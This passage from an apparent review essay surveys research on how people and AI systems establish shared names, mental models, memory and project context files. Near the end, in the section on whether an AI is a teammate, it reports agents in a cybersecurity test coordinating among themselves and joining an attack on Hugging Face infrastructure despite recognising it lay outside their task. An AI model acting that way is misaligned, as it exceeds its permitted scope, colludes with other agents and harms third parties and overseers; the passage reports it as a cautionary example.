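and then forms a training pair (u*, u) for every other u in V that is longer than u* or led to a wrong guess. Here u* is "brown dog on sofa", and training makes it more likely relative to each of the other three. If only success counted, both of the first two descriptions would beat the last two, and the model would have no reason to prefer four words to seven. If only length counted, "dog on sofa" would beat everything.

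This procedure does not compare a description with those from earlier rounds. The speaker still learns to shorten its descriptions over a game because the listener also has the game's history. "Dog on sofa" may fail in the first round but be the shortest description that works from the fourth round on, once the listener has seen which dog the speaker meant by similar words.

The trained speaker, based on Gemma 3, then played with people, 65 of whom saw photographs and 60 tangrams.

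| | Photographs | Tangrams |
|---|---|---|
| Change in message length over the game | −41% | −29% |
| Change in listeners' success over the game | +16% | +27% |

By the last time a picture came up, people also responded faster to this speaker than to the comparison models. A speaker trained only on success was more accurate, but its messages were much longer and grew by 7% during photograph games. It reused its old words without dropping any. When Vaduguru and colleagues paired a speaker trained only on length with a GPT-5-mini listener, the listener's accuracy on photographs fell almost to chance.

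These results are much better than those of the mixed pairs in the tangram game with GPT-5, but the task was easier. Listeners chose from four pictures instead of ten, and the model never had to interpret a person's description. Vaduguru and colleagues had also adjusted the tangram speaker's vision using people's written descriptions of tangrams before training it to be brief. It therefore started with some information about what people see in these figures, which Jones and colleagues suspect GPT-5 lacked.

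A model can also learn to be brief without any interaction history. Wright and Suhr (2026), in *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, trained a second model to predict where a person would look in a picture after hearing each word of a description. They used its predictions to reward the speaker model, in one version rewarding only the words needed to bring the listener's gaze to the target. Average length fell from 15.4 words to as few as 4.0, and human listeners' success rose from 75.2% to as much as 80.0%. Every description was a one-off, so the speaker and listener had no earlier names to draw on.

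### Keeping a record of agreed names

Another approach is to store agreements outside the model, where a person can inspect them. *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (Bingham, 2026) proposes a record with three lists: names the partners have agreed on, names they are still negotiating, and names they have ruled out.

In one of Bingham's examples, a director says "lady facing right diamond head", which could fit two tangrams, so the program lists both as possible meanings. The director then says "pointy feet", which fits only one of them, and the program moves that name to the agreed list. If a misunderstanding came up later, a person could find the wrong entry in the list.

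Bingham tested a program of this kind on recorded tangram games. It searched the web for images that matched a description and compared them with the 12 figures. Its first choice was right 42% of the time, or 29% once Bingham removed images that looked like tangrams, because some were copies of the answer. People choose correctly 77% to 80% of the time. These percentages measure how well the program matches a single description to a picture, so they don't show whether keeping the record helps.

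The program also never speaks, so it can't ask what a name means. It adds a name to the agreed list when only one figure seems to fit, even though the director has confirmed nothing, and it can't remove the name later. In Clark and Brennan's terms, the list records one side's interpretations without the acceptance that would make them common ground. Bingham's follow-up, *TRACE* (2026), still leaves interactive use to future work.

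Whether a user has agreed to a proposal affects what an assistant should do later. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that offers to decline future sales pitches. One user accepts, and another moves on without answering. When the next pitch arrives, the assistant should decline it only for the first user. The researchers tested four models with several memory systems, and none handled both cases correctly in more than 23% of matched pairs.

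Telling the model whether the user had accepted the assistant's proposal, as well as what the proposal was, raised this score from 9% to 34% for a Qwen model and from 7% to 41% for a DeepSeek model. It hardly helped a Gemini model. A record therefore needs to include who accepted what, but a model may still not use it. According to *Frame of Reference* (2026), a record of common ground must also be easy to search and update, and must track each participant's perspective. Bingham's three lists have no place to record that a director and matcher understand the same name differently.

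### What these results mean for theories of common ground

Zeng and colleagues doubt that the short names they got with their explicit prompt reflect anything like human common ground. When people shorten a name and keep using it, that is evidence that they have come to see the object in the same way and can rely on this shared view. A model's short names aren't evidence of this if it was told to shorten them.

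An outside pressure to be brief doesn't by itself rule out common ground. The principle of least collaborative effort assumes people are under such pressure too. If a manager tells two clerks to keep their messages short, the names they settle on are still shared. It matters more whether the speaker uses a short name because this partner has understood it.

The explicit prompt tied brevity only loosely to the partner's understanding. It told the director which round it was and when to switch to one or two words, so the director could have shortened its descriptions on schedule even if the partner had understood very little. The prompt did allow longer descriptions for a partner who kept making mistakes. The training by Vaduguru and colleagues tied brevity more closely to understanding, because a short description counted only if the listener then chose the right picture. Even so, the speaker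 may have learned to drop words whenever a picture comes up again.

Changing the partner would help tell these possibilities apart. Hawkins and colleagues found that people give longer descriptions again when they meet someone new. Researchers could tell a model that has been calling a basket "rect picnic" that a new matcher has joined who hasn't seen the earlier rounds. If the model returns to a fuller description, it is treating the short name as something it established with the old partner. If it keeps using "rect picnic", its brevity depends only on repetition. None of these studies included this test.

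The results also bear on how much people need to keep track of each other's knowledge. Jones and colleagues suggest that paired models may succeed either because they can reason about a partner's mind well enough to settle on names, or because settling on names doesn't require such reasoning. The speaker trained by Vaduguru and colleagues had no separate component for representing its listener, which favours the second explanation. However, a large network could learn to represent its partner without such a component, and nobody has looked inside these models to check.

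A model's success also can't show how people succeed, because people can't consult an exact transcript of earlier rounds. At most, it shows that simpler mechanisms can be enough for a system with a perfect record of the conversation.

The training results suggest that priming alone does not explain why names get shorter. Priming predicts that speakers will reuse words, and the speaker trained only on success did so, but its messages grew longer. The human pattern appeared only when training also penalized length, as the principle of least collaborative effort would predict.

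Pickering and Garrod argue that partners who are similar enough mostly don't need to model each other, and two copies of one program are about as similar as partners can be. The copies' success fits this claim but is a poor test of what less similar partners need. A person and a model have to notice when a name has failed and fix it, which GPT-5.2 often didn't manage with the baskets.

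## Mental models in teams of people and AI agents

A nurse who holds out a clamp before the surgeon asks for it relies on her mental model of the surgeon. If an AI system monitors the patient's vital signs, she also needs to know which of its warnings to act on, and the system may have no representation of her.

Human teams whose members have similar and accurate mental models tend to perform better. The same may hold when one member is an AI. *A Framework for Developing and Using Shared Mental Models in Human-Agent Teams* (Scheutz, DeLoach and Adams, 2017) treated this as a hypothesis that still needed testing.

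### What each side would have to know

In a mixed team, a shared mental model has three parts:

- the person's model of the AI, including what it can do and when it makes mistakes
- the AI's representation of the person, including what they know, want and are likely to do next
- agreement between the two about the task and who does what.

According to *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams*, each team member's mental model draws on prior knowledge, the task itself, what the system's designers provide, and experience with teammates. As the members work together, their models may converge until the members predict the same things about some part of the task or about each other. The shared mental model consists of the parts of their models that lead to these matching predictions.

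The review found that researchers had measured these parts very unevenly. Almost any AI system has a model of its task in a loose sense, but systems built for one task usually did not infer anything about their users. By 2022 no study had measured the mental models of both the human and the AI members of a team, and nobody had shown a quantitative link between a human–AI shared mental model and better performance. Researchers have studied people's mental models far more. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reviewed 88 studies of what people believe about AI systems and found that researchers used the concept of a mental model in different ways and measured it with many methods.

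The review also argues that similarity is often the wrong goal. Two colleagues with different expectations can each adjust, but much of an AI system's behaviour is fixed. Suppose a museum's software warns staff about queues every 15 minutes, but Ana believes it warns them as soon as a queue forms. Her belief is wrong, and she has to change it. In such cases, the accuracy of the person's model is what matters. Language models are more flexible, since Ana could ask one for more frequent warnings, but she can't correct the kinds of mistake it tends to make just by asking.

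The AI's mental model is harder to measure. The review pointed out that an AI system couldn't easily fill in a questionnaire. A language model can, but its answers may have little to do with what determines its actions during the task. It would be more informative to ask both partners the same factual questions, such as who will cover the café at noon, and then check whether each acts on its answers. Researchers can also look for mismatches in what team members say as they work. The usual method relies on experts to code the conversation afterwards, so Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026) propose an alternative in *Are you with me?*.

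### Learning when an AI is wrong

The best-studied question is whether people learn when to trust an AI's advice. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) use the term "error boundary" for the line between the cases an AI gets right and those it gets wrong. A person with a wrong mental model of this boundary may accept bad advice or reject good advice.

To study how people learn the boundary, Bansal and colleagues built a game in which objects move along an assembly line and a simulated AI called Marvin labels each one as defective or not. The player can accept Marvin's answer or press a "compute" button that always gives the right one. Accepting a correct answer earns 4 cents, accepting a wrong one costs 16 cents, and computing earns nothing. The researchers decided at random which objects were defective, so players could learn when Marvin was wrong but not how to judge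 the objects themselves.

If *p* is the probability that Marvin is right about an object, accepting his answer pays off on average when

4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) > 0, which means *p* > 0.8

A player therefore needs to find the kinds of object on which Marvin is right less than 80% of the time.

One player worked with a version of Marvin that was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. After a costly mistake, she stopped trusting it on small red circles. She then lost money on small blue circles, learned to reject its answers on those, and made another mistake on a red one. She worked out that colour didn't matter only after that. Most of her mistakes came in the first 45 rounds.

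Players earned more when one simple rule, such as "red squares", described Marvin's mistakes than when there were two, such as "red squares and small circles". They generally earned less when the objects had more features, because there were more possible rules to consider.

Bansal and colleagues then made Marvin's mistakes less consistent. Using small circles as an example, the table shows the four versions and what a player would gain on average by accepting Marvin's answer.

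| Marvin's error rate on small circles | Error rate on other objects | Average gain from accepting, small circles | Average gain from accepting, other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | −16 cents | +4 cents |
| 85% | 0% | −13 cents | +4 cents |
| 70% | 0% | −10 cents | +4 cents |
| 85% | 15% | −13 cents | +1 cent |

In the first three versions, the share of players who made the best choice rose over time to 100%, but in the last version it stayed close to 50%. An occasional mistake outside the usual pattern made it very hard for players to see the pattern.

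The payments may explain part of this difference. In the last version, a player who always pressed "compute" gave up only 1 cent per ordinary object, so players had much less reason to work out when Marvin was reliable. Bansal and colleagues hired 25 people for each version and excluded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying. This probably also removed some who tried and failed, so the results may make learning look easier than it is.

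Still, the game is good evidence that one AI system can be more useful than another that is equally accurate, because people can work around its mistakes more easily. Bansal and colleagues conclude that a developer should sometimes choose a slightly less accurate system with more predictable errors.

A language model's errors probably resemble those in the hardest version of the game. The model may answer the same question correctly one day and incorrectly the next, and two questions that look alike to a user may differ in a way that affects its answers. Seven years after the Marvin experiments, *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) describes comparisons between AI error patterns as still rare.

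People may also generalise too broadly from an AI's mistake. In four experiments, *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) found that people generalised more broadly from an AI's error than from a similar human error, apparently because they thought AI was inflexible and couldn't learn from its mistakes. For example, someone who catches an assistant inventing a visitor figure might stop trusting it to correct spelling.

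Professional training doesn't guarantee that people will recognise an AI's mistakes. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* describes a study in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses used AI predictions to judge whether patients would need urgent care. In AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, the researchers report that participants did not reliably recognise when the predictions were right or wrong. They think this happened because the predictions changed how participants assessed the patients, not because participants were lazy or deliberately left the decision to the AI.

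Knowing more about how a system works can even lead to worse results. In *From Use to Oversight*, 48 people wrote cover letters with an assistant that occasionally suggested ungrammatical text. Beforehand, the researchers told participants either what the assistant did or how it worked. Those who learned how it worked understood it better and found it more usable, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. Perhaps the explanation made the assistant seem more trustworthy. Understanding how a language model predicts text also may not help a person decide which of its sentences to check.

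These studies don't show whether someone who uses a language model for months comes to predict its mistakes more accurately. *Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) argues that researchers usually treat people as static recipients of AI advice, even though their mental models change. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, reviewed 133 studies with human participants and found little research on how human–AI teams develop over the long term.

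### Teams that dispatch fire trucks and fly drones

Players in NeoCITIES, a simulation researchers have used for many years to study teams, have to coordinate with each other, unlike a player deciding whether to accept Marvin's answers. Three players handle emergencies in a fictional city. One controls the police, one the fire service and one the hazardous-materials unit. A tanker collision, for example, needs a squad car, a fire truck and a chemical truck. Some emergencies need vehicles to arrive in a particular order, and every emergency expires after a set time. Players therefore have to know what their teammates control and are about to do.

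In *Who/What is My Teammate?* (2021), McNeese, Schelble and colleagues recruited 60 people online. They formed ten teams of three people, ten of two people and an AI, ten of one person and two AIs, and ten of only AIs. The AI members were software agents built to play the study's game, not language models, and they couldn't use the team's chat.

The mixed teams scored higher than the all-human teams, and the AI-only teams scored highest. But people in mixed teams rated their team's shared understanding 58% lower than people in all-human teams rated theirs, and these ratings did not predict performance.

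Shared understanding may still be useful. The AI members were very good at the game, so replacing a person with an AI could raise the score even if the remaining people didn't understand what it was doing. The low ratings may also have been accurate, since a teammate who never says anything is hard to understand. Only 30 teams included people. With so few, a correlation has to reach about 0.36 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a link as strong as the one in human teams.

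*Let's Think Together!* used the same simulation to compare all-human teams with teams that had one or two AI members. People in the mixed teams trusted their AI teammates less and perceived less shared understanding. The similarity of members' mental models varied inconsistently. Communication helped both kinds of team develop a common understanding, but mixed teams benefited particularly from messages about actions and from stating their goals explicitly. This may be because people can guess some of their human teammates' goals without being told, but have less basis for guessing an AI member's.

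A similar experiment, *I See You*, varied how much spatial information teams had. Mixed teams again did better than all-human teams, and those with more than one AI did best. More spatial information seemed to make mental models more similar in mixed teams and less similar in all-human teams, but the separate comparisons were inconclusive.

Nancy Cooke's group replaced the pilot in some of its three-person drone crews with a program. In a 2018 experiment by Nathan McNeese, Mustafa Demir, Cooke and Christopher Myers, two people worked as planner and photographer and exchanged typed messages with the pilot. The pilot was a program based on a computer model of human thinking in ten crews, an ordinary participant in ten, and an experimenter trained to coordinate well in ten.

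The crews with the experimenter as pilot did best. Those with the synthetic pilot scored about the same overall as those with an untrained human pilot, but handled individual targets less efficiently. The program could fly the aircraft, but it was poor at anticipating when its teammates needed information and sending it before they asked. Shared mental models are supposed to make this kind of anticipation possible. The better results with the experimenter also suggest that one member who coordinates well can help the whole crew, though an experienced pilot differs from a novice in other ways.

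In other studies, a person plays the AI. Larson (2021) studied how 149 people in 63 teams adjusted to a new AI teammate, who was really the researchers' assistant. This method lets researchers study teammates that nobody can build yet. But like the scripted "computers" in Branigan and colleagues' experiments, it shows how people respond to what they believe is an AI. It can't show whether they would form an accurate model of a real one, which might fail in ways a human actor wouldn't think of.

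### What AI agents represent about their partners

Unlike the agents in these simulations, language models can discuss a partner's goals and beliefs. Two 2026 projects tested how well the models can infer those goals and beliefs and act on them.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Humans' ALMANAC*, recorded 25 pairs of people doing a typed version of the Map Task, in which a guide describes a route and a follower draws it. Afterwards, participants chose labels for each of their own actions to describe how clear the team's goal was, whether their partner had understood, and what they had been trying to do. This produced 2,987 labelled actions.

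The researchers then asked six language models to predict these labels. The table shows the range of accuracy for four models that had no special training on the data, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet.

| What the model had to predict | For followers | For guides |
|---|---|---|
| How clear the team's goal was | 64–75% | 35–56% |
| Whether the partner had understood | 67–76% | 34–58% |
| What the participant was trying to do | 52–60% | 23–32% |

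Followers mostly respond to instructions given in the conversation, whereas guides plan the route and watch for confusion without always saying so. The models therefore did worst where the conversation contained the fewest clues.

Even the better scores are less impressive than they look. In the test sessions, participants said on average that their partner had understood and was aligned with them in about 65% of cases. A program that always predicted this answer might have done nearly as well for followers as the models that weren't trained on the data. Those models also received the participant's earlier labels, which an assistant in ordinary use wouldn't have. A much smaller model trained on the data reached 84% when predicting whether a follower thought the guide had understood, so models can partly learn to predict such judgements.

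When GPT-5.5 also received the followers' own labels for what they were thinking, its accuracy at predicting the type of their next action rose by only two percentage points. The labels may be too coarse, since "executing agreed plan" doesn't indicate whether someone is about to draw or type. The study tested how well models can interpret a conversation between two people. No model took part as a partner, so the results don't show how well models can keep track of someone they are working with.

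Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, tested how 19 models respond when a teammate needs something. In some of the 240 tasks, a teammate holds a crucial fact without realising it matters. In others, a teammate becomes upset and withdraws, or nobody is responsible for a job that needs doing. The researchers scored each model only on tasks it could solve alone with all the facts, so that failures reflected poor teamwork rather than a lack of skill.

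| Dimension of teamwork | Five leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Seven open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out what teammates know | 88% | 30% |
| Acting on a need without being asked | 73% | 16% |
| Bringing an upset colleague back into the work | 45% | 9% |

In one task, the model bought supplies for a university, and a supplier announced that prices would rise by 9% on Monday. An absent colleague had an approved order worth £18,640 scheduled for that day. GPT-6 Astra checked the team's queue, found the order and placed it early, saving £1,677. Claude Opus 5.5 read the notice four times but protected only its own orders. In another task, a colleague had scheduled a patient with a latex allergy fourth for surgery, although the rules required him to go first. Claude Opus 5.5 noticed the mistake, but GPT-6 Astra missed it.

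In 80% to 88% of the models' failures on the three kinds of task in the table, nothing in the messages that the researchers checked indicated that the model had noticed the problem. A model might notice a problem without mentioning it, so the true share of unnoticed problems could be lower.

In negotiations, by contrast, the leading models had the information they needed about their teammate but didn't hold out for a better deal under pressure. They asked about the teammate's needs in 99% of runs, and when the teammate behaved normally they found the best split of resources 84% of the time. When the teammate pushed hard and threatened to leave, they accepted a weaker split in 81% of runs. The loss was small, as the deals still achieved 95% of the best possible joint score.

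The teammates in these tests followed scripts or were other language models. A human colleague may give subtler signs of needing help, or may simply ask. The scores also measure only whether an agent acts on what a teammate needs, not whether the two have similar expectations of each other.

### Whether shared models improve performance

To show that sharing mental models helps, an experiment has to change how well a person's expectations match an AI's while keeping the AI's skill the same. The emergency simulations changed who was in the team, so they can't separate the effect of matching expectations from the effect of skill. A 2018 study by Nader Hanna and Deborah Richards found that people who reported more shared understanding with a virtual character also performed better, but *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* points out that this finding relied on the participants'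 own ratings.

A 2020 experiment by Felix Gervits and colleagues came closer. Teams did better when their robots had a system for maintaining common knowledge than when they didn't. But the robots shared this knowledge with each other, and the researchers didn't measure what the person believed. The result therefore shows that robots that keep each other informed are more useful to a person, but not that the person and the robots shared a mental model.

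The Marvin game provides better causal evidence because the researchers controlled how easy Marvin's mistakes were to learn, and players earned more when learning them was easier. However, Marvin had no model of the player, so the benefit came only from the player's accurate model of Marvin. *From Use to Oversight* reports that people who better understood how the assistant worked let more errors through, so a person's knowledge must be the right kind as well as accurate.

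People's sense of alignment is a poor predictor of performance, even between humans. In half of the ALMANAC pairs, the guide could watch the follower draw. These pairs reported more alignment throughout the task, but their routes were no more accurate (65%, versus 67% for the others).

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, found that on average people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. This suggests that people don't usually form accurate models of the AI systems they work with. If they did, they would know when to rely on the system and when to overrule it, and should at least match the better of the two. The losses came mainly in decision-making tasks. Results were significantly better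 in tasks that involved creating something, such as text, but far fewer experiments had studied them.

The result also depended on whether people or the AI were better at the task. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%, so people would have done better by always accepting the AI's answer. In another experiment, on identifying birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. This fits the idea that a good model of the AI's errors matters, though the meta-analysis did not measure mental models. It also found no significant benefit from showing people the AI's explanations or confidence, both of which are supposed to help people understand the AI.

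The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so most used systems that gave a single recommendation and could not discuss it. An assistant that can answer questions gives its user more chances to find a mistake, but also more chances to be persuaded. Combining people and AI tended to lower performance on tasks where the AI outperformed people. Current models outperform people at many more tasks, so combining them probably lowers performance more often now.

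This evidence supports the claim that people do better with an AI when they can tell which of its answers to trust. That claim is narrower than the one about human teams. Nobody has yet shown that a human–AI team performs better because both sides hold similar models of the task and of each other.

### Whether an AI is a teammate

People call AI systems teammates despite the lack of such evidence. *What's in a Name?* (2026), which compares the labels "teammate", "support" and "tool", notes that use of "teammate" has outpaced the evidence about it.

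The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues against calling AI systems teammates. He thinks the term leads users to expect something that designers can't deliver, so they may end up "misled, deceived, and disappointed". He prefers terms such as "supertool" and "active appliance", which make it clear that the system serves people's goals and that people remain in control. The results on initiative give some support to his concern. A colleague on leave might reasonably expect a teammate to deal with her order before the price rises, but she wouldn't expect this of a tool and would make other arrangements.

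The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* argues that an AI system can be a teammate, although it accepted in 2022 that AI systems fell well short of being effective ones. Its definition of a team requires members to depend on each other, so a soldier's map is not a teammate, however useful, and several people who separately report to the same officer are not a team. But a teammate need not work as a person would, so a search dog can be part of a rescue team. The report also holds that teammates need not have equal authority and that a human should be in charge.

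It defended the term mainly because of what the term leads researchers to study. Someone designing a teammate rather than a tool has to ask whether it will offer help, notice when a colleague is struggling, and adapt when the situation changes, as well as whether it works. Wu and colleagues, for example, took the eight dimensions of their tests from research on human teams and found weaknesses that tests of individual ability would have missed.

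Being a good teammate isn't always desirable. Wu and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test found a way to communicate with each other and joined an attack on the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, despite recognising that this was outside their task. Investigators at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, attributed this partly to "a general inclination to help their 'peers'". The committee insists on human control to prevent this kind of outcome, but the word "teammate" alone doesn't imply human control.

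Separating the two uses of the word resolves much of the dispute. Researchers can use the idea of a team to decide what to test without telling users that they have a new colleague. By the committee's definition, an assistant that writes the museum's report when asked is closer to a tool. If it also watched ticket sales, told Ana to open a second entrance, and relied on her to report what was happening at the door, it would be doing a teammate's job. Ana would still need to know how often its advice was wrong.

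## What carries over from one session to the next

Ana has to use an assistant for some time to learn how often its advice is wrong. Nearly all the experiments with AI partners described so far lasted one session, so they give little evidence about what remains a week later. A person leaves a session with memories and perhaps a new habit, but the assistant keeps only the text that the product saves and later puts back in its context window.

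### One phrase, a week later

When the museum's analyst types "do it the usual way", she means that the model should leave out school groups, compare with the same week last year, put the chart above the text, and use no decimals. The phrase works in a new conversation only if the product has stored those instructions and retrieves them, and the model applies them.

ChatGPT's first memory feature, which OpenAI launched in April 2024, kept a list of separate notes. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026), it wrote notes only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember something. If an analyst repeated her instructions every Monday but never asked ChatGPT to remember them, it might have saved no note. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, "dreaming", that draws on many past chats to build a picture of the user. A much-expanded version followed in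 June 2026 and can pick up repeated instructions like hers.

The result is a summary, not a transcript. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that memory does not retain every detail, and that ChatGPT looks for past context only when this is likely to improve a reply. ChatGPT might keep the analyst's four instructions in full or reduce them to a note that she likes short reports with a chart. She can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but it may leave out things that ChatGPT can still use. ChatGPT may also list the sources it used below a reply, but that list can be incomplete too. She therefore can't be sure what past context the assistant has until she sees the report.

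Whether the phrase works also depends on where she types it, because Anthropic gives each project in Claude a separate memory. OpenAI offers a similar setting.

| Where she types "the usual way" | What the assistant can draw on |
|---|---|
| A new ChatGPT conversation with memory on | Whatever ChatGPT has stored and judges relevant |
| A ChatGPT project with project-only memory | Other conversations in that project |
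| A temporary ChatGPT conversation set to "Unpersonalized" | Nothing from earlier conversations |
| A different project in Claude | That project's own memory |
| Claude Cowork, which carries out longer tasks, running on her own computer | Nothing from Claude's memory of her chats |

The analyst therefore has to remember which conversations belong together. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude does not store government identity numbers, criminal history or immigration status in memory, even if the user has allowed it to remember sensitive topics.

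OpenAI tests whether ChatGPT's memory recalls facts about the user, follows her preferences, and accounts for the passage of time. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the company's scores.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying accurate over time | 52.2% | 75.1% |

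These are large gains, but 71.3% is still low for someone who relies on several preferences at once. If ChatGPT had a 71.3% chance of following each of the analyst's four instructions, independently of the others, it would follow all four only about 26% of the time (0.713⁴). The real figure could be much higher, because one note may hold all four instructions, in which case ChatGPT would follow either all of them or none. OpenAI's test questions may also be harder than a weekly report.

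The third score reflects a problem with the old notes, which went out of date. The new system can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over, which is easy because the note includes a date. Nothing in "leave out school groups" indicates when it will stop applying. If the museum's director changes the policy by email, ChatGPT might find the message through a connected Gmail account, on plans that allow this. Otherwise the analyst has to tell ChatGPT about the change.

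All three tests concern what the assistant knows about the user, not what the two have agreed on. The memory systems that Chen, Chen and colleagues tested mostly failed on agreements, even when they stored plenty about the user.

### People who come back for weeks

A longitudinal study, which follows the same people over time, could show whether a person and an assistant grow more alike or learn to predict each other. *Co-Adaptation in an Ecosystem of Human–Machine Dyadic Interaction* (Beccia and Massaro) follows one graduate student of scientific writing at a Korean university, who revised a paper with ChatGPT once a week for seven weeks, in conversations of 11 to 25 turns. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, with hidden instructions to act as an English writing teacher.

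Three groups of researchers analysed the same seven conversations between a student and ChatGPT, looking at style, at shared words and topics, and at how the two sides' language changed. The group that studied style found that the two sides' styles grew further apart over the weeks, and suggested that ChatGPT's unnatural way of conversing had hindered alignment. The conversations involved only one student, so they can't establish what usually happens. They also date from before ChatGPT had persistent memory, so anything that carried over from week to week probably had to come from the student.

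Long, Gero and Chilton (2024), in *Not Just Novelty*, followed 12 people for three weeks as they used an AI tool for science communication. After exploring the tool, the participants could anticipate what it would produce, and they rated it as more useful than at the start. The improvement came mainly from customising its prompts. They had formed a better mental model of the tool and adjusted it to suit them, although it had no model of them.

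Beccia and Massaro also mention that words ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve", have become more frequent in human speech. If people are picking them up from ChatGPT, some of its vocabulary does outlast the conversation. But a word that millions of people adopt is a convention of the community, not one that a particular user and assistant have established between them.

None of these studies measured what both partners expected of the task and of each other at the beginning and again weeks later. A 2026 scoping review cited by Lindley and colleagues calls for more longitudinal work on people's mental models of AI. To study both sides, researchers could ask a user and her assistant the same questions every week, such as which visitors the report should count. They could then create a pseudo-pair baseline for persistent memory by secretly swapping in another user's stored memory and measuring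 how much worse the reports became.

### Records that outlive their meaning

Teams often record their agreements in shared files, which any member or AI agent can open. Lindley and colleagues studied how well this works in two teams and in their own group at Microsoft Research.

The first was a scientific team, four of whose members took part between March and June 2026. They kept slides, notes, data definitions and specifications in a store called Common Context. Before an agent wrote any code, it asked the team questions one at a time, and the members discussed their answers. Three people gave different answers to one question and only then learned that they disagreed. Afterwards the members had a common language for the work. However, much of the discussion that had helped them reach it was never recorded in the files, so when one person passed work to another, the files showed what the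 agent had done but often not why.

The second team, seven machine-learning researchers, planned its work in two-week cycles. Members sometimes thought they were pursuing the same goal but understood its priorities differently, and discovered this only at the next meeting. Agents made this worse by producing more code and analysis than any one person could follow.

Lindley and colleagues' own group kept the most extensive written record. From March to October 2026, it stored its goals, specifications and meeting transcripts where agents could read them. The agents consulted the goals first, but the group often didn't update these as its thinking changed in meetings and in conversations with agents. The 186 transcripts did record the meetings, but they added to the group's difficulty in knowing what information an agent was acting on.

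The researchers conclude from these cases that a record needs a status as well as content. A goal may be current or out of date, and some members may accept it while others oppose it. An agent does not learn any of this by retrieving the goal. The researchers suggest recording the reasons for important decisions, and checking a record's status before any action that would be hard to undo.

Suppose the analyst's note reads "leave out school groups, because the ticket system counts them twice". After somebody repairs the ticket system, anyone who reads the note can see that it may no longer apply. If the note didn't include the reason, it would still look as valid as when it was written.

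The cases are more useful for generating ideas than for testing them. The teams were small, one was made up of the researchers, and nobody has yet tested whether the proposals help. The researchers relied on interviews, observation and work records, which don't directly measure what anyone had in mind.

Programmers who use coding agents often add a context file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which explains how the project is organised and how to work on it. The agent receives this file at the start of every task, so it serves as a memory that the team writes itself. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents real programming tasks with and without such files. An agent had written some of the files, and the project's developers had written the others.

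| Tasks | Who wrote the file | Change in tasks solved (percentage points) | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 from popular projects | An agent | −0.5 | +20% |
| 138 from lesser-known projects | An agent | −2 | +23% |
| 138 from lesser-known projects | The developers | +2.4 | up to +19% |

None of the changes in tasks solved was statistically significant, though the developers' files did significantly better than the agents' own. The files did change how the agents worked. When a file mentioned a tool called uv, the agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. With the files, they also ran more tests and read more of the code, which raised the cost. Descriptions of how a project was organised did not help them find the right part sooner.

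The study scored agents on whether their code worked. Many instructions in a context file serve another purpose, such as keeping code in the team's preferred style, and an agent could follow all of these without solving any more tasks. Similarly, "no decimals" makes the analyst's report look right to her but does not make the visitor numbers more accurate. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting these files to requirements an agent couldn't find elsewhere in the project.

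Other tests of such files had mixed results. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites one in which the files helped agents solve tasks, one in which they saved time, and one in which they made no measurable difference to correctness. The paper also describes how agents can fail to read written rules or fail to follow them. Some projects keep their rules for AI contributions in a separate file that the agent has to open, and without a reminder agents opened it in only 12 of 347 runs. Even when the rules were in the prompt, agents in another study complied with only 67% of them, though compliance rose to 88% when a program outside the model checked the same rules. A team that depends on a rule is therefore better off enforcing it than assuming that the agent shares it.

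### When the model changes

An update can also disrupt the collaboration even when every record is still correct. The analyst may have learned over several months which of the assistant's figures she needs to check. If the developer then replaces the model, what she learned about the old one may not hold for the new one.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, proposed a way to measure this. Their compatibility score is the share of cases the old system got right that the new one also gets right:

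C = (cases both systems get right) / (cases the old system gets right)

Suppose both systems answer the same 100 questions.

| | New system right | New system wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Old system wrong | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, and C is 72/80, or 0.9. The new system makes half as many mistakes as the old one, but eight of its ten mistakes are on questions where the user had learned to trust it.

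In the Marvin game, a player gains 4 cents for accepting a right answer and loses 16 for accepting a wrong one, so an update can cost her money even if it improves the system. A player who knew exactly when the old system was right would accept those 80 answers and earn 80 × 4 = 320 cents. If she keeps the same habits after the update, she earns 72 × 4 − 8 × 16 = 160 cents, half as much. Once she has learned the better system's pattern of mistakes, she can earn 90 × 4 = 360 cents. Her old habits would lose money overall if C fell below 0.8.

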